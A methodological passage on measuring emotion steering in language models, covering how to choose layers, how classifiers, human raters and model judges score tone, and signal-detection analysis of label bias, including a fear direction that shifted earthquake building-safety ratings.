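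Keeman's causal evidence doesn't settle the matter. Keeman used activation patching to copy activations from a text about one emotion, such as rage, into a run on a scene about another, such as grief. All 17 attempts succeeded, and Keeman concludes that the copied activations carried only a general signal that the text was emotional, which helped the model name the scene's own emotion. But Keeman defines success as a shift toward the emotion of the source text. By that definition, the copied activations made the model more likely to answer "rage", so they did carry a specific emotion.

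The sequence matters for steering whether it involves two mechanisms or one, because a sadness direction added early may have little effect on the label if later layers work out the emotion again from the user's words. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, Keeman found 12 of 16 attention layers whose removal reduced accuracy on the scenes without emotion words by more than 20 percent. In the larger models, there was at most one such layer. Almost any disturbance can therefore produce wrong labels in a small model, so the researcher needs to add random vectors of the same size at the same layers as a control.

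### The best layer to read is not always the best to steer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in three models that accept text, audio and images. They compared the layer where probes read emotion best with the layer where adding an emotion direction changed the model's writing most. This group is different from the one behind the emotion-circuits study.

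| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 27, the best layer for reading in Qwen, is the last one. A steering vector added there can only make some words more likely than others, because no later layer remains to process it or carry it to other tokens. On 30 neutral prompts, adding a joy direction at layer 27 raised an outside classifier's probability of joy by 0.021, while adding a random vector raised it by 0.019.

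The same joy direction raised the probability by 0.152 at layer 18, and by 0.549 when the researchers steered layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together. They describe the last result as a 26-fold gap over layer 27, but this compares four layers with one, and each of the four received a vector as large as the single one. Comparing layer 18 with layer 27 is fairer and gives a gap of about sevenfold, although the 95 percent interval at layer 18 just includes zero. A larger sweep of all 28 layers supports the general pattern, with the strongest effects at layer 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness, though the sadness peak was only 0.040.

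The evidence from the three models is uneven. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to count reading and steering as dissociated if the two peaks were at least five layers apart or if the correlation between the two curves was below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion, but none met the second. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.55, so layers that were better for reading tended to be somewhat better for steering too. In MiniCPM, steering four layers toward joy had no detectable effect (an increase of 0.022, with an interval that included zero), so its best steering layer may be the highest point of a nearly flat curve.

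To explain the gap, the researchers propose that a layer is good for steering if the emotion is already readable there and enough layers remain to act on the change:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, a(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here a(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and L_max is the last layer. The thresholds θ and τ set how readable the emotion must be and how many layers must remain. The formula correctly predicted a peak at layer 20 in Qwen. In Phi-4 it predicted layer 16, and the actual peak was at layer 15. In MiniCPM it missed by nine layers. The two close predictions are weak evidence for the formula, because the researchers fitted two thresholds separately to each model to predict one peak.

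The activity experiment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides independent evidence that a layer where an emotion can be read may not be a good layer to steer. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings of the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors predicted the model's preferences about equally well at different layers, but steering with those vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers. They suggest that attention heads there may read the emotion from the words describing each activity. If so, a vector added in a later layer would come too late to affect those heads.

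### How a badly chosen layer produces a one-sided effect

Wang and colleagues scored the emotion in the text that their models generated, so their best steering layers are the best layers for tone. They did not measure the effect on judgment at each layer, and it could peak at different layers. Suppose a researcher adds the sadness direction at three layers of a 28-layer model, steering both the message and the answer. The invented figures below give the increase over the unsteered model in percentage points.

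| Steered layer | Replies that sound sad | Happy messages labeled "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 30 |
| 14 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 |

Steering with a sadness direction changes only tone at layer 20, only judgment at layer 8, and both at layer 14. Testing layer 8 or layer 20 alone therefore wouldn't justify the claim that sadness directions in this model affect only judgment or only tone.

The usual way of choosing a layer makes the first mistake likely. A researcher who tries several layers, keeps the one that makes the replies sound saddest and tests judgment only there has chosen the layer for its effect on tone. She should instead measure both tone and judgment at a range of layers. If she wants to compare the best layer for each, she should choose those layers on one set of messages and measure the effects on another, because the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the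 true effect.

She should also compute the direction separately at each layer, as Wang and colleagues did, because a "sad" vector from layer 20 could have little to do with sadness at layer 10. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities among their 171 emotion vectors was fairly stable from the early-middle layers onward, but that pattern would stay the same even if all the vectors rotated together between layers.

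Steering several layers at once reduces the risk of missing the layers that matter for either tone or judgment, so it suits a first test of whether a direction can affect judgment at all. But the added vectors accumulate across layers, making the total change larger than the change at any one layer. It is also unclear from a positive result which layer produced the effect.

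## Measuring the tone of the reply

An experiment that varies the layer, the tokens and the steering strength can produce thousands of replies, each of which must be scored for tone. An emotion classifier, human raters or a second language model can score them. All three can mistake an emotion that a reply only describes for the reply's own tone.

Suppose a user writes that she and her sister have stopped speaking, and the steered model answers, "You must be heartbroken. Here are three ways to reopen the conversation." A classifier will probably score this reply as sad because of the word "heartbroken", although the reply sounds brisk. If steering leads the model to mention users' sadness more often, the sadness score will rise even though the replies sound no sadder. This error is especially harmful when comparing tone with judgment, because the researcher would record a change in the model's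 judgment of the user's emotion as a change in tone.

### What each instrument scores

| Instrument | What it returns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion classifier | A probability for each emotion label | Emotion words raise the score whoever they describe, and similar emotions compete for the same probability |
| Human raters | An intensity rating for each emotion | Individuals disagree, and a vague question mixes the writer's emotion with the characters' |
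| Model judge | A yes or no, a rating, or a choice between two texts | The answer can depend on how the question is worded, especially if it names the target emotion |

A classifier is cheap to run, gives the same text the same score every time and has no information about which texts the researcher steered. But it may not be very accurate. Two of the studies below use the same DistilRoBERTa classifier, which sorts English text into six emotions and a neutral class. Its reported accuracy is 66 percent on a balanced test set, compared with about 14 percent by chance. Its seven probabilities must sum to 1, so a text that sounds both angry and disgusted can't score close to 1 on both. Human raters can give both emotions a high rating if each has its own scale.

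Unlike a classifier, a model judge can follow instructions, such as to ignore the events in a reply and rate only its tone. The researcher still has to check that it does this, for example by comparing its ratings with human ratings on a sample of replies.

### Human ratings of steered text

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of human ratings with a classifier in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They built a vector for each of six emotions from Reddit comments and added it at every layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their strength setting, λ, multiplies the raw difference between the class means, so a λ of 0.15 does not mean 15 percent of the activation norm. For each emotion, the model answered 19 prompts, such as "Come up with a fairy tale" and "Compare the quality of coffee and tea", at eight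 strengths from 0 to 0.35.

The researchers recruited 227 people whose first language was English. They kept 190 after excluding those who did poorly on a short test of recognizing emotion in text or finished suspiciously fast. Each participant rated the 48 texts for one prompt in random order, and ten people rated each text. Participants scored each text from 0 to 7 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and comprehensibility.

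The table gives the average rating for the emotion the researchers steered toward. The last column gives the correlation between human ratings and classifier scores across the eight strengths.

| Target emotion | Unsteered | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
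| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.54 | 0.971 |

Steering toward surprise did not work. Its rating went from 1.47 to 1.18, and the correlation with the classifier was only 0.157.

Comprehensibility stayed high up to a λ of about 0.15 and then fell. For anger, disgust and fear, it was between 5.79 and 5.91 without steering and still at least 5.66 at 0.15. At 0.35, it was 4.10 for anger, 4.11 for fear and 2.77 for disgust. For joy and sadness, it fell only a little even at the highest strength. Diallo and colleagues recommend a λ of about 0.15 to amplify the emotion without harming the text. But the amplification at that strength is modest. The anger rating was 1.63, close to the bottom of the seven-point scale and lower than the 1.97 at 0.10.

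A tone score is hard to interpret without also measuring how easy the text is to understand. At a λ of 0.35, the classifier gave disgust-steered text a score close to the maximum, although human raters found much of that text hard to understand. Enough unpleasant words can produce a high score even if the sentences make little sense.

Some tone scores can also hide a failure to produce the intended emotion. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, report that directions derived from emotion probes can shift the valence of generated text, but a valence score can't distinguish anger from other unpleasant emotions. When Diallo and colleagues steered toward anger at full strength, the average joy rating fell from 2.43 to 0.59, which would count as a clear shift in valence. But raters perceived almost as much disgust in those texts (2.68)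 as anger (3.10).

#### How well the classifier agreed with people

The six correlations average 0.776. The paper's abstract presents this figure as agreement on text quality, but the researchers calculated it from emotion ratings. Each correlation uses only eight pairs of averages. If human ratings and classifier scores both rise with steering strength, the correlation will be high even if they disagree on many individual texts. The figure therefore supports using this classifier to see whether a target emotion rises with strength, but it doesn't show that the classifier can score a single reply accurately.

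For example, human raters perceived more than three times as much anger in text steered toward anger at the highest strength as in unsteered text, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2. Its disgust score for the same texts rose from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5. A researcher who counted a reply as angry only if "anger" was the top label would have concluded that steering toward anger mostly failed.

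For the other emotions, the classifier's scores for non-target emotions stayed flat or fell as the steering strength increased, while human raters often perceived several unpleasant emotions at once. Diallo and colleagues conclude that the classifier is highly selective. But its scores must sum to 1, which could produce much of this pattern by itself, because a disgust score near 1 leaves almost nothing for anger or fear.

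Human ratings are unreliable when few people rate each reply. For the five emotions that steering affected, the reliability of a single rater, measured by an intraclass correlation, was between 0.24 and 0.43. Averaging ten raters increased it to between 0.71 and 0.87. With three raters, the standard formula for averaged ratings gives a reliability of roughly 0.5 for sadness, which is too low for comparing individual replies.

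The effect sizes in the abstract also need careful reading. The value of 0.616 for disgust measures how much perceived disgust depended on which emotion the researchers were steering toward, averaged over all strengths. The interaction between target emotion and strength comes closer to measuring whether a stronger disgust vector produces more disgust. Its effect size is 0.238 for disgust, 0.117 for anger and 0.098 for sadness.

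#### Whose emotion the raters scored

Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said rather than what is said, and compare it to a filter that leaves the facts the same. One of their examples doesn't fit this definition, because the steering changed the facts and much of the sadness belongs to the characters. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about a father with an office job and a family that laughs at television comedies after dinner. With sadness at 0.35, it wrote about a father who works long hours in a factory for little pay and children who "feel sad and distant".

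The researchers told participants to rate the emotion the text conveyed, not the emotion they felt while reading it. This instruction excludes the reader's feelings but doesn't separate the narrator's from the characters'. A high sadness rating could therefore mean the narrator sounded sad, the story was about sad people, or both. The experiment shows that people notice the effect of steering on emotion in the text as a whole, but not how much of that effect was on tone.

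### What counts as success

Published success rates for steering can be much higher than these ratings suggest, partly because a success rate depends on what the judge has to decide. The emotion-circuits study, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports success in 91.22 percent of cases when steering Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct toward six emotions.

Each input was a short first-person account of an ordinary situation followed by a good, neutral or bad outcome. To build the directions, the researchers told the model to reply in a given emotion and recorded its activations at the last token of the input. They subtracted the average over the six emotions for each account. For the test, they removed the instruction and added the direction at the last input token in layers 11 to 20:

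h ← h + 8·RMS(h)·v

RMS(h) is the root mean square of the activation's components, which equals the activation's norm divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. This model has 3,072 dimensions, so the vector the researchers added at each of ten layers was about 14 percent as long as the activation.

GPT-4o-mini then received the reply and the name of the target emotion, and judged whether the reply's style matched that emotion. Wang and colleagues prompted it to focus on tone and attitude rather than on whether the content was positive or negative, and they also checked its answers by hand. The success rate ranged from 67.71 percent for surprise to 99.58 percent for happiness, and was between 93 and 97 percent for the other four emotions.

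A yes to this question means the judge found the style compatible with the target emotion. It doesn't measure how strong the emotion was, and the same reply could match both anger and disgust. Naming the target may also encourage the judge to find it. The researchers give no match rate for unsteered replies, so it is unclear how many of the successes steering produced. An unsteered model might respond to a bad outcome with "I'm sorry to hear that," which could count as sad.

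The judge also rejected many replies. When the researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering succeeded in 93.30 percent of cases for happiness and 92.60 percent for surprise, but in less than 5 percent for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. They suggest that safety training makes this model resist negative emotions. But it replied angrily in 95.83 percent of cases when the prompt told it to, and changing selected neurons and attention heads at double strength produced disgust every time. Steering may instead have failed because the layers or the strength were wrong for Qwen.

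The first-person inputs also do not solve the "heartbroken" problem. Two thirds of them end well or badly for the user, so a sympathetic reply may name the user's feelings. The judge's instruction to ignore positive or negative content helps, but it does not cover replies that describe someone else's emotion.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, avoided this by giving their models no user to sympathize with. For each of 400 emotionally neutral words, they asked Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT to write one realistic sentence containing the word. They built the steering vector for each emotion by adding up the vectors of features that were active on words people associate with that emotion. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a few features out of many thousands.

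The researchers scored the sentences with the same DistilRoBERTa classifier that Diallo and colleagues used. It classified most of the sentences generated without steering as neutral. As the steering factor increased from 0 to 20, the average score for the target emotion rose in both models, and the scores for the other classes generally fell. Because most sentences were neutral without steering, this result is easier to interpret than a high score on emotional accounts.

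Still, a model can write about an emotional person even when the prompt mentions none. As a made-up example, given the word "window", a model steered with a sadness vector might write "The widow wept at the window" or "Another window, another gray morning to get through". A classifier could score both as sad, although only the second has a noticeably sad voice. Wu and colleagues' classifier scores do not distinguish a sad character from a sad voice.

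In a second, qualitative experiment, the researchers asked the model to play someone in an emotional situation and describe that person's feelings. In one question, a hungry diner sees a waiter bringing a steak. Without steering, the diner longed to start eating. With steering toward calm, the diner was already eating and said, "I am finally at peace." The steered text was calmer, but the model also changed the event and stated an emotion in the first person, which fit the role-play prompt.

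### Separating the writer's voice from the emotions described

The simplest way to avoid mistaking mentions of emotion for tone is to choose prompts that don't involve an emotional person. Questions about train times or the difference between coffee and tea give the model little reason to mention anyone's feelings, so if raters find an answer mournful, that is good evidence that its tone is mournful. The researcher can also include emotional messages, which are closer to the way people use a support chatbot, but she should report those results separately, because a larger effect there could come from replies that mention the user's emotion more often.

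The second remedy is to score tone with and without the sentences that attribute or report emotions. A coder who doesn't know which replies came from the steered model marks each sentence that attributes an emotion to the user or a character. The coder also marks sentences in which the model reports its own emotions, since self-reports are a separate outcome. The researcher then scores tone on the full reply and again on the unmarked sentences. In the reply about the sister, the coder would mark "You must be heartbroken" and leave the practical advice, which does not sound sad.

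If a sadness effect disappears after this step, most of it came from the marked sentences. Those sentences may still have contributed to the reply's tone, since a sentence like "Oh, you poor thing, you must be absolutely heartbroken" both attributes an emotion to the user and has an emotional tone of its own. The researcher should also report the proportion of sentences marked in each condition. An increase under steering could be an early sign that the model's judgment has changed, though it can't replace a direct question about the user's emotion.

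Raters can also separate a reply's tone from the emotions it mentions by answering two questions. The first is "How does the writer sound?", with a scale for each emotion. The second is "What emotions are mentioned, and whose are they?" For the reply about the sister, a rater might score the writer low on sadness and note that the text mentions the user's sadness. For "The last train leaves at 11:40. After that the platform is empty until morning" (also invented), the same rater might score the writer higher on sadness and note that the text mentions no emotions.

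A few practice items like these would show whether raters understand the difference. A model judge can answer the same two questions, preferably without being told the target emotion. Because a classifier can't answer them, the researcher should test it on replies for which human raters answered the two questions differently. If its scores follow the emotions mentioned rather than the writer's voice, it is unsuitable for measuring tone.

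### Holding the content fixed

Some experiments reduce the problem by fixing what the model has to express and measuring only how it expresses it. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model for one sentence about a given event with a good or bad outcome. The prompt specified a tone, such as formal, and told the model to keep the event and the outcome unchanged. The steering vector pushed toward a different tone, such as casual.

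The researchers built the directions by comparing texts that described the same event and outcome in four tones: formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained. They then removed each direction's component along a shared sentiment direction, which separates positive outcomes from negative ones. Steering with what remained should therefore change the wording without making the described outcome better or worse.

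GPT-4o first checked whether the unsteered sentence had the tone the prompt asked for, and 152 of 160 prompts passed. For each of these, it compared the steered sentence with four others, one produced without steering and three produced by steering in a random direction, toward a wrong tone and toward the opposite tone. GPT-4o was told the target tone but not which sentence was steered, so a tendency to find that tone in any sentence would not favor the steered one. It chose the steered sentence in 92.8 percent of the 608 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose it in 93.6 percent of the same comparisons.

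In a separate check, 150 of the 152 steered sentences (98.7 percent) kept the requested positive or negative outcome. This is strong evidence that steering can change tone without reversing the outcome, but weaker evidence that the content stayed the same, because a sentence about a delayed train could become one about a lost ticket and still have a negative outcome.

None of the four tones is an emotion in the sense used here. Enthusiasm comes closest, and steering from restrained to enthusiastic had the lowest win rate, with 128 wins, 29 ties and 3 losses. Steering between formal and casual won 318 of 320 comparisons. An emotional tone may therefore be harder to change in this design, but one pair of tones is too little evidence to be sure.

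A researcher could adapt the method by giving the model a good outcome, such as a job offer, and steering toward sadness. She should ask the judge whether the reply preserves every stated fact, as well as whether the outcome is still good. Removing the shared sentiment direction is riskier here than for formality, because unpleasantness is part of sadness and this could remove some of the emotion she wants to test.

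Speech allows a further test because a speaker can say the same words in different voices. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) steered Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Moshi produces a running transcript of its speech along with the audio. Kuli forced that transcript to follow 720 emotionally neutral sentences while adding emotion directions built from recordings of ten speakers. A speech-emotion classifier then scored the audio.

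The table compares the steered speech with real recordings of each emotion. The word error rate is the number of errors in an automatic transcript divided by the number of words in the intended sentence.

| Steered toward | Score for target emotion | Score for "happy" | Target score of real recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.163 | – | 24.3% |
| Angry | 0.177 | 0.328 | 0.717 | 32.2% |
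| Happy | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.633 | 61.8% |
| Sad | 0.650 | 0.037 | 0.448 | 51.4% |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 71.5% |

The sad direction scored higher than real recordings, and the other directions scored lower. Every condition used the same script, so these scores can't come from sentences such as "You must be heartbroken". But word errors rose, so the script did not fully control what listeners would hear, and the classifier may have responded partly to slurred or garbled speech.

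Kuli also added four random directions of the same size, which left the emotion scores almost unchanged. The size of the added vector therefore doesn't explain the emotion scores, but garbling still might, because the word error rates with random directions stayed between 21 and 29 percent. A more direct control would be to distort unsteered speech until its word error rate matched the steered speech's, and then score its emotion.

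The scores for anger show why researchers should report every emotion and not just the target. Steering raised the anger score from 0.001 to 0.177, but the happy score was almost twice as high. Kuli traces this to the directions themselves. The angry directions from two separate groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly higher than the 0.60 between the angry and surprise directions across those groups. Removing half of the component that the emotion directions shared raised the anger score to 0.288 and lowered the happy score to 0.162, but it also lowered the surprise score from 0.139 to 0.044.

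## Measuring the judgment of someone else's emotion

A researcher can check a model's judgment of someone else's emotion against a known answer, whereas raters can disagree about how a reply sounds. She shows the steered model messages from people whose emotions she knows, asks which emotion each writer feels, and counts the answers. The counts are easy to misread, because a steering direction that makes the word "sad" more likely can change the model's answer without changing how it interprets the message.

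### The basic test

The labels for the messages have to come from people, not from the model under test. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used 6,800 event descriptions whose writers reported which of 13 emotions they felt. Self-reports don't rely on a third person's guess, but the text may not show everything the writer felt. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) points out that a text labeled "disgust" may also contain anger. The researcher should therefore compare the steered model's score with the unsteered model's, not with a perfect score.

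She also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Free text is hard to score under steering because a steered model may change its phrasing without changing its judgment, as Zhou notes in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026). Tak's and Shu's groups compared the model's scores for each emotion word as its next token. If an answer is several tokens long, the researcher can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, as Zhou did. This sum tends to favor short answers, so the options must be worded the same way with and without steering.

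The results belong in a confusion matrix, which shows how often the model gave each label to messages with each true emotion. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 happy, 100 sad and 100 angry messages. Each cell gives the count without steering, followed by the count with a sadness direction added.

| Writer's emotion | Labeled "happy" | Labeled "sad" | Labeled "angry" |
|---|---|---|---|
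| **Happy** | 90 → 82 | 5 → 14 | 5 → 4 |
| **Sad** | 5 → 2 | 80 → 93 | 15 → 5 |
| **Angry** | 5 → 3 | 35 → 70 | 60 → 27 |

Accuracy falls from 77 to 67 percent, and the matrix shows that most of the new errors are angry messages labeled "sad". The drop in accuracy alone would suggest that steering made the model worse at recognizing emotions in general. A test using only sad messages would have shown an improvement from 80 to 93 percent.

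Real models also confuse particular pairs of emotions. When Shu and colleagues copied activations related to disgust into the model's processing of other texts, the answer often changed to "anger" rather than "disgust". These cases would count as failures in a success rate for disgust, even though the intervention changed the label.

The messages should vary in difficulty. If the unsteered model labels every message correctly and confidently, a moderate change in its judgment may not alter any answer. Tak and colleagues analyzed only texts that each model had already labeled correctly, at least 2,700 per model. That suited their aim of finding where the model computes a correct label, but in a test of steering, accuracy on such texts could only stay the same or fall.

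### Asking the question in a separate branch

If the researcher asks the model about the user's emotion after the model has replied, the reply can influence the answer. Suppose a steered model responds to the user with the new job by writing, "A new place can be a lonely thing. I hope the smiling lasts." The model may then label the user "sad" because the word "lonely" is in the conversation, and the researcher could mistake an effect on tone for an effect on judgment.

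The researcher should therefore ask the question in a separate branch, starting from a saved copy of the processed message, so that the reply isn't in the model's context. She can also measure how much the reply would have affected the answer by giving the unsteered model the message and the steered reply, asking the same question, and comparing its answer with the one it gives after its own reply. Since the model isn't steered in either run, any difference comes from the text of the replies.

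### When "sad" wins as a word

Even in a separate branch, an emotion direction can change the label by raising the probability of the answer itself. Just before a language model chooses its next token, it gives each word w a score, called a logit. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the logit is the dot product of the last activation h and an output vector u(w) for that word. If the researcher adds s·ρ·v at the last layer, the logit changes as follows:

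logit(w) ← u(w)·h + s·ρ·(u(w)·v)

The second term doesn't depend on the message. If the sadness direction v is closer to the output vector for "sad" than to the one for "happy", steering favors "sad" over "happy" by the same amount for every message.

Suppose that for a cheerful message, the model's logit for "sad" is 3 points lower than its logit for "happy". If these are the only two options, the probability of "sad" is about 5 percent. Steering that raises the "sad" logit by 4 points relative to "happy" increases that probability to 73 percent. For a message on which the model was evenly divided, the same steering raises the probability of "sad" from 50 to 98 percent. The model hasn't extracted anything new from the message in either case. If the researcher adds the vector at an earlier layer, later layers may change its effect, but the residual stream can still carry part of the vector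 directly to the output.

#### A study that trained for the emotion word

The 2025 latent-space study *Emotions Where Art Thou* shows how hard this explanation can be to rule out. For each target emotion, the researchers trained a small network to shift the model's activations at selected layers. The training pushed the log-probability of the target emotion word at least 0.5 above those of its synonyms, and those of the synonyms at least 10 above those of the other emotion words. A second part of the training objective kept the shifted activations close to the original ones.

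The researchers then counted how often the target word was the model's top prediction for the emotion of an input text. On English texts, steering Llama 3.1 8B toward sadness raised this rate from 22 to 99 percent, and steering it toward envy raised it from 0 to 92 percent. The paper also prints three texts rewritten under steering, including an angry version of a calm tweet about waiting in line, but it does not score them, so the study does not measure tone.

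The training objective and the test both concern the probability of emotion words, so successful training should produce a high score. Raising the required gap between the target emotion and the others from 1 to 20 increased the rate for "sad" on French texts for children from 31.2 percent to 99.6 percent.

The study also doesn't separate correct answers from false alarms. In OLMo 2, the unsteered rates for the nine emotions on English texts add up to 96 percent, as one would expect if each rate were a share of the same set of texts. If so, steering toward anger, which raised the anger rate from 21 to 100 percent, made the model label essentially all of those texts "angry", whether the writer was angry or happy. The small change in the model's activations doesn't show that it could still distinguish the two when asked.

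Log-probability, another common measure, has the same limitation. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, adding a vector derived from images raised the log-probability of the injected emotion and lowered the average for the other five. A preference for one word could also produce this pattern.

#### Controls for the emotion word

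Extra questions can help distinguish the model's preference for the word "sad" from a change in how it interprets a message. The examples in the table are invented.

| Control | Example | Result that suggests a word effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary letters in shuffled order | "A: angry, B: sad, C: happy", with a new order for each message | The effect shrinks or disappears when the answer is a letter |
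| A person with no stated emotion | "A courier left a parcel at number 12. How does the courier feel?" | "Sad" gains as much here as it does for emotional messages |
| A non-emotion question with the same answers | "Which word comes first in the alphabet: sad, happy or angry?" | The model answers "sad" |
| A consequence without emotion words | "What does this user need most?" | The label changes, but the choice of what the user needs does not |

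Having the model answer with a letter prevents steering from favoring an answer merely because it is an emotion word. The researcher should pair each emotion with each letter equally often, in case the model prefers one letter or position. Using letters is an incomplete control because emotion words such as "sad" are still in the list of options, and steering could make the model attend more strongly to one of them and output its letter. Replacing the emotion words with descriptions, such as "has lost something important", reduces this problem.

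The courier question should include "can't tell" as an option. A rise in "sad" answers shows that the effect doesn't depend on evidence of sadness in the message. But it could reflect a change in judgment, because the steered model may attribute sadness to everyone. The alphabet question is better at ruling this out, because nobody's emotion is relevant to it.

The question about needs comes closest to the reason for measuring judgment in a support chatbot. For the user with the new job, the options could be "tips for the first day", "someone to check on them tonight" and "help with a complaint", which fit a happy, sad and angry user respectively without naming an emotion. The researcher should first confirm that the unsteered model usually chooses the expected option for messages with known emotions. The model's answer can also depend on how cautious it is, so this question should supplement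 the emotion labels.

She should also keep the factual check on each message, such as asking when the user's job starts.

### Sensitivity and label bias

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can distinguish two kinds of cases from how readily they give one of the two answers. To apply it to sadness, the researcher needs two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of sad messages that the model labels "sad", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of all other messages that it labels "sad". She then calculates:

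d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures sensitivity, which is how well the model distinguishes sad messages from others. The second, c, is the criterion, which is how much evidence the model requires before it answers "sad". A negative c means the model answers "sad" readily.

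In the invented confusion matrix, the unsteered model has a hit rate of 0.80. It also labels 40 of the 200 happy and angry messages "sad", so its false-alarm rate is 0.20:

d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68

c = −½[0.84 + (−0.84)] = 0

With steering, the hit rate rises to 0.93 and the false-alarm rate to 0.42:

d′ = 1.48 − (−0.20) = 1.68

c = −½[1.48 + (−0.20)] = −0.64

Sensitivity is unchanged but the criterion has moved toward "sad", which is label bias. The table compares this result with two other invented results that would have a different explanation.

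| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Label bias | 0.93 | 0.42 | 1.68 | −0.64 |
| Better discrimination | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Worse discrimination | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0 |

We can't use accuracy to make this distinction because it depends on the mix of messages in the test set. If the only question is whether each message is sad, the unsteered model in this example is correct 80 percent of the time. Label bias raises its accuracy to 86 percent when 80 percent of the test messages are sad, and lowers it to 65 percent when 20 percent are sad. So the same change in the model could look like an improvement in one paper and damage in another.

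Pooling all the messages that aren't sad can hide differences between emotions. In the confusion matrix, d′ for sad versus happy messages rises slightly, from 2.49 to 2.56, but d′ for sad versus angry messages falls from 1.23 to 0.95. The researcher should report both comparisons as well as the pooled value.

She also needs more messages than she might expect from a simple accuracy test. With 100 sad messages and 100 others, a d′ of 1.68 has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.40. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about ±0.13. A small experiment may therefore fail to detect a real change in d′.

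#### When one label takes over

If H or F is exactly 0 or 1, its z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of sad messages and other messages. This makes z finite, but it can't recover information that the answers no longer contain.

Zhou steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, while it classified photographs of emotional scenes as happiness, sadness, fear or neutral. At every positive strength tested, steering with the sadness direction made the model answer "sadness" 98.6 to 100 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the four classes, was between 25.0 and 26.4 percent, where chance is 25 percent. If success had been measured only by how often the model gave the target label, the steering would have seemed nearly perfect.

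Zhou rejected these strengths under a rule that other experimenters could adopt. Balanced accuracy had to stay at or above 85 percent of its unsteered value, with a minimum of 51.9 percent, and the target label could make up at most 80 percent of answers. No strength of the sadness direction passed, so Zhou could not use that direction in the main experiment.

#### What the criterion leaves open

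A change in c does not show where in the model the bias arises. Suppose the model computes evidence for sadness from each message and answers "sad" if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold by 0.64 has the same effect on the answers as adding 0.64 to the evidence from every message. The first change makes the model give the label "sad" more readily, while the second makes it interpret every user as somewhat sadder, but both produce the same H and F.

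The difference matters for a chatbot because a model that judges everyone to be sadder may also act on that judgment. The controls for the emotion word can help test for this. If the bias affects the model's choice of what users need as well as its choice of labels, a preference for the word "sad" can't fully explain it.

### A fear direction that shifted a safety criterion

Zhou's main experiment shows a large shift of this kind in a judgment about danger. The model looked at photographs of buildings after earthquakes and rated each building Green (safe to enter), Yellow (restricted use) or Red (unsafe). It first wrote a structured description of the damage, then chose a rating based on that description, similar past cases and a set of safety rules. Of the 65 buildings in the test set, 37 were truly Red.

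Without steering, the model rated only 10 buildings Red, all correctly, and missed the other 27 unsafe buildings. Zhou then added a fear direction at layers 22 to 24 of 28. Zhou derived this direction from photographs of emotional scenes, after filtering out images related to earthquakes, rubble and other disasters.

| Condition | Red ratings | Share of unsafe buildings found | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
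| No steering | 10 | 27.0% | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 38 | 75.7% | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0% | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction added | 14 | 32.4% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Adding fear helped the model find many more unsafe buildings, but it also led to 10 false alarms among the 28 buildings that were not Red. The criterion fell by 1.515, and sensitivity did not improve. A happiness direction raised the share of unsafe buildings found by only 2.7 percentage points, so not every emotion direction had this effect. But since no sadness direction was usable, Zhou could not determine whether other unpleasant emotions would have the same effect as fear.

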